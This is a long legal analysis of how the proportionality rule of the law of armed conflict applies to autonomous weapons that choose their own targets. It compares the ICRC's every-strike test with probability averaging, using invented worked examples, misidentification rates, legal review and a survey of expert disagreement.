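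These declarations concern how to value the military gain. They do not determine when an attack begins, or establish that everything an autonomous weapon hits belongs to the same attack. For the ICRC, whether strikes form one attack depends on how they relate to each other, for example whether they are all meant to destroy one composite target. The radar strikes in its example form one attack because they are all part of an assault on an air-defence system. If the same munitions searched for any radar over several days, with no common plan, the attacker would have to value the gain from each strike separately.

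The reading a commander adopts can change the result substantially. Suppose the planners of the drone with four missiles expect it to find four radars during a raid. They estimate a one-in-ten chance that any given radar will be next to houses. They expect a strike there to kill eight civilians and a strike anywhere else to kill none. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a radar is worth, so these figures only illustrate what goes into the comparison.

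| Reading | When the judgment is due | Expected civilian harm | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation (ICRC) | Before the search | Eight deaths if the radar is near houses | What that radar's loss adds to the raid |
| Each strike is an attack that begins with the strike | Once the drone has found the radar | Eight deaths or none, depending on where the radar is | What that radar's loss adds to the raid at that point |
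| The whole flight is one attack | Before the search | 3.2 deaths on average over four strikes | What the loss of all four radars adds to the raid |

The average in the last row is four strikes multiplied by a one-in-ten chance and eight deaths. It makes the flight look fairly safe, although there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one strike will be next to houses and kill eight people. Treating the flight as one attack lets the planners offset that strike against three harmless ones. Under the ICRC's reading, they must consider the strike near the houses by itself, because every possible strike has to be lawful.

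The strike-based reading can lead to a different answer from the ICRC's even when the civilian harm is the same. Destroying the radar brings much less military advantage than the planners expected if headquarters has called off the raid by the time the drone finds the radar, and more if the raid is in progress and that radar is guiding missiles at the aircraft.

Measuring advantage over the whole raid can also lead planners to count the same gain several times. Suppose destroying the four radars opens a corridor for bombers. A planner who weighs the value of the whole corridor against the harm from each strike counts that value four times. The ICRC's wording avoids this if the "military advantage that each strike offers" means that strike's own contribution. If destroying three radars is enough to open the corridor, destroying the fourth may add very little. Eight expected deaths are then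 much harder to justify if the fourth radar is the one in the village.

The ICRC's condition that the attack as a whole be a finite event prevents a commander from justifying a harmful strike by keeping the drone in the air longer and adding the value of every further radar it might find. The planners therefore need to decide before activation which targets belong to the raid and when it ends.

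## Can a commander judge a strike whose time, place and target are unknown?

Before activation, planners can decide which kinds of target a raid includes and when it ends, but not where those targets will be. A commander who sends a loitering munition after a radar truck approves the truck's destruction without knowing whether it will be in a field, at a crossroads or beside a row of houses. Some lawyers think nobody can judge proportionality without that knowledge. Others think a commander can, after first limiting what the weapon may encounter.

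### The sceptical argument

The argument against advance judgment runs as follows:

1. The proportionality rule calls for a judgment about a particular attack.
2. When a weapon finds its own target, the facts that determine the harm and the advantage are still open at activation. Nobody knows which object the weapon will strike, or where or when.
3. A judgment made without those facts is either empty, because it amounts to saying that enemy radars are worth destroying, or a guess.

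It follows that when the weapon strikes, nobody has made the judgment that the law requires.

Sari gives the most developed recent version of this argument. He holds that the proportionality rule applies only once there is an actual target, but he does not conclude that commanders may ignore it or that these weapons are unlawful. He sees three ways to comply. First, a person can assess the strike after the weapon has found its target, which requires the weapon to share its sensor data and will almost certainly slow the attack. Second, software can make the assessment, though he thinks current AI cannot yet do this adequately. Third, the commander can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that there is never any harm to weigh against the military advantage. That would make the weapon much less useful, and Sari adds that avoiding harm to people is easier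 than avoiding all damage to civilian objects, such as the barns and power lines found even in empty farmland.

Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, is sceptical of a narrower group of weapons, those that wait and search for targets. Amoroso thinks planners can settle proportionality beforehand for weapons that do not loiter, on missions planned against known targets.

The ICRC (2026) accepts the second step of the argument. The March 2026 edition of its position paper says that users of autonomous weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike. It concludes that users must judge every strike that could happen, which is a much bigger task than judging one, but it does not conclude that advance judgment is impossible.

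Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disputes the argument's assumption that a human has to make the judgment. On Jensen's reading, Article 57 requires an analysis, which software may one day do as well as a person or better. Even if Jensen is right about the law, this does not help a commander whose munition cannot do the analysis.

### Does uncertainty rule out a judgment?

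Trumbull, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that most long-range attacks would be unlawful if any gap in a commander's knowledge ruled out a proportionality judgment, and adds that the law does not hold combatants strictly liable for all the civilian harm they cause. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) explains that an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes 15 is judged on the five.

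Jensen points out that the people who deliver weapons often know very little about the target. He borrows a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot flies to bomb an enemy position hidden by bad weather. The pilot has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Jensen also quotes the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that nobody has been able to call back a projectile since the first human threw a rock in anger.

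These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker defence of a weapon that selects its own target. Ekelhof's pilot could not see what stood around the target, but a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular position before takeoff. Likewise, a crew that fires a cruise missile at a headquarters cannot know who will be walking past when it lands, but can find out whether there is a school next door. A commander who sends a munition after any radar in a district cannot say which buildings will be near the one it strikes.

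The appeal to reasonableness is also incomplete, because reasonableness governs how good a forecast must be but not what it must cover. Schmitt and Thurnher's attacker expected five deaths from one strike on one target. For the radar truck, an honest forecast would list several outcomes: no deaths if the truck is in a field, perhaps one if it is near a village, and many if it is in a town. A commander could prepare this list very carefully and still not know whether the law permits the launch.

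The third step of the sceptical argument is the weakest, because a person can know something about every possible strike without knowing which one will happen. Suppose the munition can search only a stretch of desert with no people, buildings or roads. The commander then knows that a strike anywhere in it will harm no civilians. Sari could say that the rule does not formally apply until the munition finds a radar, but that concerns when a legal duty arises, not what the commander knows. The law on mines also counts against the sceptics, because it requires soldiers to judge proportionality in advance.

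The sceptics have a much stronger case when the search area includes both a field and a town. If destroying the radar would be lawful in the field but unlawful in the town, a general finding that the radar is worth some risk to civilians is not enough to justify the launch. The commander also needs a way to rule out a strike in the town or a reason to disregard that possibility.

### Can the commander set the terms beforehand?

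Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, propose that people set the terms of the proportionality balance before launch and that the weapon follow them. They treat the two sides separately because they think a machine could handle one far more easily than the other.

Estimating civilian harm is easier than weighing it against military advantage. American forces already estimate it with the collateral damage estimate methodology, which considers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, how nearby buildings are constructed and how likely people are to be inside them. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a weapon to do something similar. But the procedure determines how senior the officer who approves the attack must be, not whether the attack is proportionate. That officer still has to weigh the estimated deaths against the military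 advantage.

Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on how the battle is going. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore suggest that a person decide in advance how many civilian deaths destroying a certain kind of target could justify, and program that number into the weapon as a ceiling. The ceiling would have to be very low or adjustable. They think one civilian death for one tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the fighting were too light to justify even one, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed ceiling. An operator could reset an adjustable ceiling just before launch, or by remote link while the weapon was searching.

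This proposal answers the objection that advance judgment is empty, because the commander has decided how much harm a target is worth. Some will find it repugnant to set such values on civilian lives. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that the ceiling need not be exact, because the test is reasonableness and commanders have always had a fairly broad margin of judgment.

In practice, a ceiling on civilian deaths is useful only if something can estimate how many civilians are near the target when the weapon finds it. A ceiling of one death would be useless on the Harpy, which cannot tell a field from a village. With weapons like that, the commander has to judge proportionality when deciding whether to launch. Schmitt and Thurnher expected this to remain the normal case for some time. Humans would decide proportionality by choosing where to send the weapon, how to program it and when to revise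 its instructions, and they would remain fully responsible. An operator who approved an imprecise weapon for use in a city would break the proportionality rule if excessive harm was reasonably likely.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof defended this kind of judgment in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015). She was replying to Sebastian Wuschka, who had argued that autonomous weapons necessarily break the proportionality rule because machines cannot apply it. Crootof agreed that machines cannot apply the rule but said they do not need to. In her view, a commander may lawfully authorise such a weapon after determining that "any of its possible actions" within a defined area and a limited time would be proportionate.

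Crootof's example was the Harpy, whose user knows that it will attack only radars, within a certain area and for a limited time. That is enough to assess the expected military advantage, at least roughly, but not the expected civilian harm. The time may also be long, since the Harpy NG, a newer model, can fly for up to nine hours, according to a description Jensen quotes. Crootof warned against long-range unsupervised missions and missions in unknown territory, and a nine-hour search over a district that nobody has surveyed would seem to be both.

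### Every strike, or the average?

Suppose nobody looks at the target's surroundings after activation, and the weapon cannot assess them. The commander must decide whether to launch based on a list of possible strikes. There are two obvious ways to do this.

One approach is to require every possible strike to be proportionate. The ICRC holds that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, whatever triggers them, throughout the weapon's area and for as long as it is active. It says users must also account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before the strike. It considers this feasible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes. Crootof sets much the same condition, but argued that these weapons can already be lawful, while the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict them.

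Taken literally, a test covering "any and all possible strikes" would prevent almost every launch, because a bus could always arrive unexpectedly. The reference to reasonably foreseeable changes makes the test workable. But it is less definite than it sounds, because the ICRC does not say how unlikely an event must be before a commander may disregard it.

The other way is to average. The commander multiplies the harm from each possible strike by its probability, adds up the results and asks whether the total would be excessive. It is hard to find anyone who openly defends this for autonomous weapons. The nearest support comes from Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, who write about targeting in general. They consider an attacker who is not sure that the target is military, and suggest that the attack becomes lawful when

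value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

They then break down the probabilities, using the example of a strike on an insurgent commander who may or may not be in a certain building. The chance of achieving the desired effect depends on whether the commander is there, whether the strike would kill them, and whether their death would disrupt the enemy. The chance of unintended harm depends on whether the attacker has mistaken a civilian target for a military one, and whether the strike would then kill or damage what it hit.

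This supports including probability in the balance. But the formula concerns doubt about one target in one place, so it doesn't justify averaging over a search area, as if a harmless strike in a field could make up for an excessive one in a town. Schmitt and Schauss also describe their thoughts as somewhat tentative and warn that using the formulas as mechanical calculations would badly distort their intent.

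The proportionality rule refers to the harm an attack is "expected" to cause, but its drafters did not mean "expected value" in the mathematical sense of a probability-weighted average. The word therefore does not in itself support averaging. Schmitt and Schauss report that the drafters chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", and that the official who reported on the drafting could not explain the difference. They think the chosen phrase requires more certainty. If so, a very slight risk may not count as expected harm. That would be a problem for averaging, which includes every risk however small, and a reason not to read the ICRC's "any and all" too literally.

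The legal case for averaging is strongest if a weapon's whole flight counts as a single attack. The commander would then not have to justify a strike in the town as a separate attack, because it would be one possible outcome of the flight.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A munition will destroy the radar truck wherever it finds it. The strike would kill no civilians in open ground, one near a village and 12 in a town. The longer the munition searches, the further the truck may have driven.

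| Where the strike happens | Civilian deaths | Probability ten minutes after launch | Probability six hours after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Near a village | 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| In a town | 12 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Average deaths** | | **0.03** | **1.4** |

The average for six hours is (0.70 × 0) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.10 × 12) = 1.4.

Suppose, only to compare the two tests, that destroying the radar could justify at most three civilian deaths. The law sets no such number for any target. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and that comparing civilian deaths with enemy losses cannot settle whether harm is excessive.

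After ten minutes, the launch passes both tests because the worst possible strike kills one person and the average is close to zero. After six hours, it still passes the averaging test because the average of 1.4 deaths is well below three, the most that destroying the radar would justify. It fails the every-strike test because a strike in the town would kill 12, four times that limit, and a one-in-ten chance of such a strike is plainly foreseeable.

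Averaging looks worse when the same decision is repeated. If a force launched 100 such munitions and each struck after six hours, it could expect about ten strikes in towns, which would account for 120 of the 140 expected deaths. All 100 launches would pass the averaging test, even though a commander who could see the truck in the town would have to call off each of those ten strikes.

Excluding the town solves the problem, because the munition's worst possible strike then kills one person and the average falls to 0.2. The commander accepts a one-in-ten chance that the truck survives because it is in the town. This strongly supports the every-strike test, because the commander can rule out the unlawful strike while giving up only a little military advantage.

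It also shows how a strike in the town differs from a malfunction. Suppose a guided bomb has a one-in-a-thousand chance of veering into a block of flats and killing 40 people. It would be odd to judge the launch as if the bomb were sure to hit the flats, and no instruction to the bomb could rule out a malfunction. But a munition that strikes the truck in the town is working as intended, and the commander who allowed it to strike there could have forbidden it.

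To use the every-strike test, the commander needs to know which places the truck could foreseeably reach and how bad a strike would be in each. Averaging also requires the probability of a strike in each place, which may change the result. If the chance of a strike in the town were 0.25 instead of 0.10, with the village unchanged, the average would be 3.2 and the launch would fail the test. Staff who know that the town is within reach may have no good way to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 25 per cent one. The sceptics' charge of guesswork is therefore a stronger objection to averaging than to the every-strike test.

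The every-strike test is usually the stricter of the two, because if no strike on the list can kill more than three people, the average cannot exceed three either. The average test can be stricter when there is a remote chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the truck will stop beside a packed stadium, where a strike would set off a stampede and kill 4,000 people. That possibility alone adds four deaths to the average, so the launch fails the average test. A reviewer who thought it too remote to be reasonably foreseeable would leave it out of the every-strike test, which the launch could still pass. A careful commander would therefore check the average too.

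Passing both tests is not enough if a better weapon is available. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, with no lower chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. If a crewed aircraft could safely watch the truck and strike it in the open, the commander would have to send the aircraft, even though the munition would cause only 0.2 deaths on average.

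### When the advantage falls

The example so far assumes that the military advantage stays constant for six hours, which is unrealistic. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. An attack early in the war offers a greater advantage than one made when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front.

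Suppose destroying the radar in the example justifies up to three deaths because the radar matters to an air raid planned for the first hour. By the sixth hour, the raid is over and the battle has moved on, so destroying the radar might justify one death at most. The average of 1.4 is then too high and the launch fails both tests, although the expected civilian harm has not changed.

With the town excluded, the munition still narrowly passes the proportionality test, because its worst possible strike would kill one person. But if the remaining advantage were too slight to justify any deaths, the strike near the village would be unlawful too, and excluding the town would not prevent it. The commander would need to end the search when the raid ends, or be able to call the munition back.

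A fall in military advantage may be easier to foresee than the movements of a truck. A commander who knows the timetable of the raid also knows that the radar will matter less afterwards. But a sudden ceasefire or a collapse of the enemy's front may surprise everyone, and a reasonable commander is not at fault for failing to predict it. Even then, a munition still searching under its old instructions relies on a balance that no longer holds. This is a weakness of Schmitt and Thurnher's fixed ceiling. One death for one tank may be reasonable on the morning of a major battle but unreasonable by the evening, and the weapon cannot detect that the battle has ended.

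They expected later systems to adjust the ceiling on civilian harm themselves in response to certain cues. The ceiling might rise when the weapon detected a concentration of tanks instead of a single one, or a tank heading towards the front instead of away from it. A sensor on the spot can detect those cues but not the cancellation of an air raid, so someone would still have to send that information to the weapon.

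### Twenty-four hours over 100 square miles

Trumbull's example of a weapon that spends 24 hours searching 100 square miles for tanks is a harder case than the radar truck, because any number of tanks may enter or leave the area. A commander could not predict which tank the weapon would find first, or where.

A long search does simplify the forecast in one respect, though. A full day includes the morning rush hour, the school run and market time, so the commander knows the weapon will be active when the streets are busiest. Under the every-strike test, the commander can ask what would happen if the weapon found a tank on the busiest street at the busiest hour. If the search area includes a city, the harm would often be excessive. The ICRC considers cities particularly challenging because soldiers and civilians are mixed together, and because damage to essential services can harm people far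 from the explosion.

An averaging commander might still launch, because most tanks stay out of cities. Trumbull does not discuss averaging, but recommends precautions for a similar imaginary weapon that hunts armoured vehicles, such as using it at night, keeping it away from schools and fitting a smaller warhead for built-up areas. The operator may still not know when or where the weapon will strike, but can be confident that it will not cause excessive harm. This is much closer to the every-strike test than to averaging, since the operator is supposed to be confident about whichever strike occurs.

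The advice about night is sound for the danger Trumbull had in mind, that the weapon might mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle, because school buses are empty at night. But houses are full then, so a strike on a real tank in a residential street could kill more people at three in the morning than at noon. The best hour depends on the place, and a weapon that searches for 24 hours could strike at any hour. To follow the advice, the commander would have to shorten the search to a single night at most.

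The commander could also move the search. If the 100 square miles were empty desert, a strike at any hour would harm no civilians, and the tanks would be military targets wherever they went. The 24-hour search could then pass the every-strike test, if destroying a tank would still be worthwhile at the end of the 24 hours. A search over a crowded city centre could fail the test even if it lasted only ten minutes.

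## What must a commander know before launch, and what training does it take?

A long search over desert can pass the every-strike test only if the desert is empty and the weapon will attack only tanks. A commander therefore has to know about both the place and the weapon before activation. Intelligence staff usually study the place in the days before an attack, while engineers and testers may have studied the weapon years earlier and in another country.

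No treaty lists what the commander must know. Bruun and colleagues describe a November 2022 workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts discussed the question. They thought a user should know what kinds of people and objects the weapon could strike, what determines whether it strikes, how the surroundings could affect it, and how and when the user can still intervene. They thought the user should also know the facts that bear on the attack's legality and the risks of malfunction and misidentification.

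For several of these items, the commander must know about both the weapon and the place where it will be used. For example, a target profile for a tracked vehicle with a long arm on top matches a self-propelled gun, but it also matches an excavator. To know whether the weapon would endanger a builder, the commander has to find out whether anyone is using an excavator in the search area.

### What the weapon will do

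The sensor limits what the weapon can tell apart. A munition with a camera can detect houses in clear weather, unlike one that homes on radar, but the camera protects people only if engineers have also written software that recognises houses and breaks off the attack.

The commander needs to know how often the weapon, using the target profile, fails to recognize a real target and how often it mistakes something else for one. A single accuracy figure can hide the second error rate, which matters more for protecting civilians.

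An enemy will try to make both rates worse. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UNIDIR collection of fictional military situations, describes a mobile air-defence missile unit hiding in a crowded city. The unit moves between narrow streets, transmits only briefly and disguises its signals as civilian communications. An attacker could loosen the target profile to catch the disguised radar, but that would make the munition more likely to dive on a rooftop antenna.

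The commander also has to know what the weapon does when something fails. If jamming cuts the data link, the weapon might return, crash at a chosen spot or keep searching. A weapon that keeps learning while active is even harder to predict. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull describes this as an extra layer of uncertainty, because the weapon may change its behaviour without human input. If it does, the test results describe an earlier version of the weapon.

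Experts disagree about how much of the engineering a commander must understand. Several people at the Stockholm workshop said that requiring deep knowledge of the programming would be neither legally nor practically feasible. One view was that users may not need to know how an algorithm works if it only describes past events, but they do if it recommends actions. A commander can judge proportionality without understanding the engineering in detail, but must be able to predict what the weapon will do in the situations it is likely to meet.

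### The weapon that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles

Trumbull uses a hypothetical drone to show why knowledge of the weapon is of little use by itself. The drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives on it and explodes. In tests it correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles, but it also misidentifies 10 per cent of school buses as armoured vehicles.

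Neither figure is the chance that a strike will hit a bus. That also depends on the traffic. Suppose 20 buses pass for every five armoured vehicles, in random order, and the drone dives on the first thing it takes for a target. On average it would recognise 4.95 of the five armoured vehicles and misread two of the 20 buses. Two of every 6.95 matches are therefore buses, which makes the chance that the drone hits a bus about 29 per cent. (If exactly five armoured vehicles and 20 buses pass, once each, the chance is about 26 per cent.)

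| Buses for every five armoured vehicles | Armoured vehicles recognised | Buses misread | Chance that the strike hits a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 20 | 4.95 | 2 | 29% |
| 50 | 4.95 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 4.95 | 10 | 67% |

The drone is the same in every row. If intelligence staff are wrong and there are no armoured vehicles in the area, the drone has an 88 per cent chance of striking one of the first 20 buses it meets. Good information about where the enemy is therefore protects civilians as well as helping the attack.

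The mix of traffic can change during the interval. At noon an armoured column is passing and the children are in class, so five armoured vehicles pass for every bus and the risk is 2 per cent. By half past three the column has gone and the school run has begun, so one armoured vehicle passes for every 20 buses and the risk is 67 per cent. A commander who approved the launch on the noon figures would badly underestimate the risk at half past three, even though the drone was working exactly as the tests predicted.

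The calculation assumes that the drone has the same one-in-ten chance of misreading every bus. But it might misread every bus with a roof rack and no others, and one in ten of the test buses might have had one. In a district where all the buses have roof racks, it would then misread every bus. The risk also grows with repeated looks. If a circling drone sees the same bus ten times and each look carries a separate one-in-ten risk, it has a 65 per cent chance of misreading the bus at least once.

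### Does a foreseeable mistake count in the balance?

Lawyers could treat the risk to the bus in two ways. One is to leave it out of the proportionality balance. A drone that dives on a bus is attacking the bus itself, so the deaths on board are not incidental to an attack on something else. The mistake then falls under the rule of distinction, which protects civilians and civilian objects in case of doubt, and under the duty to verify the target. This view fits Galić, where the judges put verification before any weighing of harm.

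The other approach is to count the children on the bus as expected incidental harm, because the commander has ordered an attack on armoured vehicles and expects, from the test results, that some strikes will hit buses instead. Schmitt and Schauss's formula for targeting under uncertainty does something similar by including the chance that the attacker has mistaken a civilian target for a military one.

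Trumbull uses both approaches. Trumbull first applies the rules on doubt and verification to misidentification, but later weighs the danger to a bus full of children against the "relatively modest military advantage" of destroying one armoured vehicle, and treats flying at night as a way to ease proportionality concerns.

The objection to counting the risk of hitting the wrong target in the proportionality assessment is that a valuable enough target could then excuse it. A commander might argue that destroying a missile launcher was worth a 29 per cent chance of hitting a bus, and the rule of distinction exists to prevent that kind of trade-off. But the duty to verify requires only feasible checks, so if the risk is left out, nobody would have to weigh the errors that remain after those checks.

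Suppose each bus carries 30 children and a strike would kill them all. At a 29 per cent risk, an average of nearly nine children would die per strike, for at most one armoured vehicle, and the launch should be ruled out on either approach. At 2 per cent, the average is 0.6, which someone who weighs the risk as part of proportionality might accept during a major battle. Someone who applies only distinction and precautions would ask whether the commander could have reduced the doubt further, for instance by having an operator look at the video before the dive. Bruun and colleagues cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary, under which commanders must get more information about a target "even if there is only slight doubt". Leaving the risk out of the proportionality assessment can therefore be stricter if a further check is possible, but more permissive otherwise.

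A commander can satisfy both approaches by making every feasible check and then weighing the remaining risk. This is also safer, since a court might adopt either approach.

Knowing the error rate also makes it harder to call the strike an accident. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an incident does not violate the law if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker took proper care. If a test report gave a 10 per cent error rate, somebody foresaw the error. Under the reasonable-commander standard, a commander who refused to read the report could not use that as a defence.

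### What testing and legal review can tell the commander

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but also reviews its weapons.

Legal reviewers assess a weapon before anyone has planned a particular attack with it. They can reject a weapon that nobody could ever use lawfully, or approve one on conditions. For Trumbull's drone, they might approve use over open country and rule out any area where school buses are running. Commanders who know these conditions have a starting point for judging a planned strike, but they learn almost nothing about that strike if they hear only that the weapon "passed legal review."

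Reviewers depend on test results, but international humanitarian law sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon, as Bruun and colleagues note. Some states and experts have proposed that the user be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects, but neither phrase specifies a percentage. Someone still has to decide whether misidentifying one bus in ten, or one in 10,000, is acceptable for a particular use.

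The commander should ask how many buses the testers used, as well as how many the drone got wrong, because a small test leaves the true error rate uncertain. If the drone misread two of 20 buses, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but by the usual 95 per cent standard the true rate could be from about 1 to 32 per cent. With 20 buses on the road for every five armoured vehicles, the chance of striking a bus would then be from 5 to 56 per cent. A test with 2,000 buses and 200 errors would narrow the range for the true rate to between about 9 and 11 per cent. Even a perfect score on 20 buses is compatible with an error rate of nearly 14 per cent.

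Those figures hold only if the war resembles the test. Trumbull warns that a system trained on synthetic (artificially generated) data may perform differently in a new environment. To expose such gaps, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether the weapon has been trained and tested for dense, cluttered cities and for the fog and smoke a commander could expect in the area. They also suggest asking whether its training data fit the region. A camera system that has learned to spare vehicles marked with a red cross might not recognise a red crescent, which has the same protected status.

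An enemy's reaction is hard to test for. Once enemy crews learn that the drone recognises armoured vehicles by their outline, they may hide the vehicles under tarpaulins and farm equipment. If engineers respond by training the drone to attack anything under a tarpaulin, the original error rate no longer applies, and someone needs to measure the new one before the next launch.

### How staff estimate civilian harm, and how quickly the estimate ages

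Armed forces use tools to estimate the harm a strike will cause. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists collateral damage estimation methods, blast-radius calculations, tables that rate the probability of civilian harm, and the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset threshold for civilian deaths.

The following simple estimate for the radar truck uses invented figures. The truck is parked in the village, and the warhead is dangerous out to 30 metres. Three houses stand within that distance, each with five people inside at night and one at midday. The walls would protect most of them, but about a quarter would die. The estimate is therefore 3 × 5 × 0.25 = 3.75 deaths at night and 3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75 deaths at midday.

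This works when the staff know where the truck is. In the targeting cycle that Dorsey describes, staff identify and verify a target before they compare weapons and assign one. With a weapon that finds its own target, they have to estimate the harm before anyone has found the target. They could divide the search area into squares and make an estimate for each. An area of 10 km by 10 km contains 10,000 squares of 100 m by 100 m, and covering each hour of the day would take 240,000 estimates. A computer can produce these in moments, but they might all rest on one pre-war census.

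The ingredients of the estimate age at very different speeds. The periods in this table are rough judgements, not figures from military doctrine.

| Information | How long it may stay useful | What can make it wrong sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Where buildings are and what they are made of | Months | Bombing, a new camp or shelter |
| How many people live in each place | Weeks | An evacuation, or displaced families moving in |
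| Daily rhythm, such as school and market hours | Days or weeks | A holiday, a curfew, a funeral |
| Traffic on a road | Minutes | A checkpoint, a rumour of an attack |
| Who is standing beside a vehicle | Seconds | Someone walking past |

The staff can use what they see to assess a strike one minute after launch, but for a strike six hours later they have to rely on patterns, such as a road usually being empty between one and five in the morning. A pattern that is reliable in peacetime can fail in war because civilians react to the fighting. Families leave a village after the first explosion and fill a road that was empty every night that month. If the weapon can strike more than once, neighbours may have gathered round the first wreck to help by the time the weapon returns.

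A commander should see each estimate of civilian deaths together with the age of the information behind it, because an estimate of 0.75 deaths looks equally exact whether the occupancy figures date from that morning or from before the war.

Dorsey, writing about software that helps people choose targets, warns more broadly that such numbers may reduce proportionality to a calculation, in which thresholds and models displace legal and ethical judgment. The danger also applies to delayed strikes, and may be greater there because the commander has no live picture to check the number against. But doing without estimates would be worse, because a commander who refuses to estimate how many people live near a road still has to decide whether to let a weapon strike there.

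### A search along a disputed border

One scenario in the UNIDIR collection combines these problems. Two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. Over 48 hours, Alpha has watched Beta's forces gather along 30 to 40 kilometres of mountainous border. Armoured vehicles stand along treelines and in fields, mobile guns are near high ground, and temporary command posts share sites with civilian buildings. Supplies move through villages, and people still live in nearby hamlets. Alpha fears an offensive and wants to strike first.

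Persi Paoli and colleagues include among their options "persistent overwatch", in which an autonomous weapon follows Beta's units as they disperse and strikes when they are exposed. The scenario doesn't say how long this lasts, but users may add such facts if they label them as additions. Suppose, then, that the weapon is Trumbull's drone and can search for six hours. The collection also leaves the legal answers to its users.

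The commander would begin with the target profile. Armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature, so their status will not change during the flight. A farmhouse used as a command post may stop being a military objective if the officers leave, but it will look the same. A drone that recognises only vehicles cannot detect that change, so the commander should keep the command posts off its target list and deal with them in another way.

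The error rate for school buses is of little help here because the fields contain tractors and perhaps combine harvesters. In the scenario, a main risk is that the drone will mistake civilian vehicles in farming areas for targets. If nobody has tested it on farm machinery, the commander lacks the most important error rate and has reason to delay the launch, test the drone on local vehicles or choose a weapon that an operator monitors.

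Users can vary the conditions in each scenario. In the favourable version of this one, the weather is clear, jamming is light and civilians are well away from the main military concentrations. If tests show that the drone can tell a tank from a tractor, the commander can list the strikes it might make along the treelines and probably judge them all proportionate.

In the adverse version, fog and smoke blur the camera image, jamming disrupts the data link, and Beta's units move quickly into cover or civilian buildings. Civilian and military vehicles mix on the village roads. The commander can no longer rule out a strike beside an occupied house and may be unable to send the drone a correction when the fog arrives.

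A six-hour search could begin in favourable conditions and end in adverse ones. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how likely fog and smoke were in the area, and what the commander should have done with that knowledge. If fog usually fills the valleys by evening, a commander cannot justify launching at three in the afternoon just because the view is clear then.

The military advantage may also change, because Alpha does not know when or whether the offensive will start. The commander needs an assessment of Beta's plans as much as a map of the hamlets, and the assessment may go out of date sooner than the map.

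A recurring question in the collection is what could ensure that the proportionality assessment "remains valid immediately prior to each strike". In the border scenario, the commander's knowledge alone can ensure this for only part of the six hours.

### Would experts reach the same answer?

A commander with perfect knowledge of the weapon and the place would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a target could justify. In *Unreliable Protection* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how far experts agree on that question.

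*Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier research report in Hebrew on the same experiment, gives the design and the numbers. The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The researchers randomly divided them into six groups and described two targets in a war, an enemy's main headquarters and a relatively small air base. They told all participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

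Participants first said whether each target was legitimate. If they thought it was, they then said how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could answer none, almost any number or a particular maximum, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They asked some participants about a specific toll of 30 deaths to see whether that number would pull their answers towards it.

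Around 90 per cent of the academics and at least 95 per cent of the officers considered each target legitimate, compared with 70 to 74 per cent of the public. But these experts disagreed widely about how many deaths would be acceptable. The table gives the median answer among participants who named a maximum, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Main headquarters | Small air base |
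|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these officers would allow 30 civilian deaths or fewer, and another quarter would allow 200 or more. Whether an attack expected to kill 100 civilians was lawful would thus depend on which officer was on duty. Leaving out the extreme answers did not produce reasonable agreement, and neither combat experience nor academic field made any real difference.

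The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an English summary, reports that the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the Americans. This suggests that national training or culture may shape the judgment, but the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of the different wars the two armies have fought.

The experts understood the rule in general terms. Unlike the public, the academics and officers on average allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. They were also less likely to choose an extreme answer, either no deaths or almost any number.

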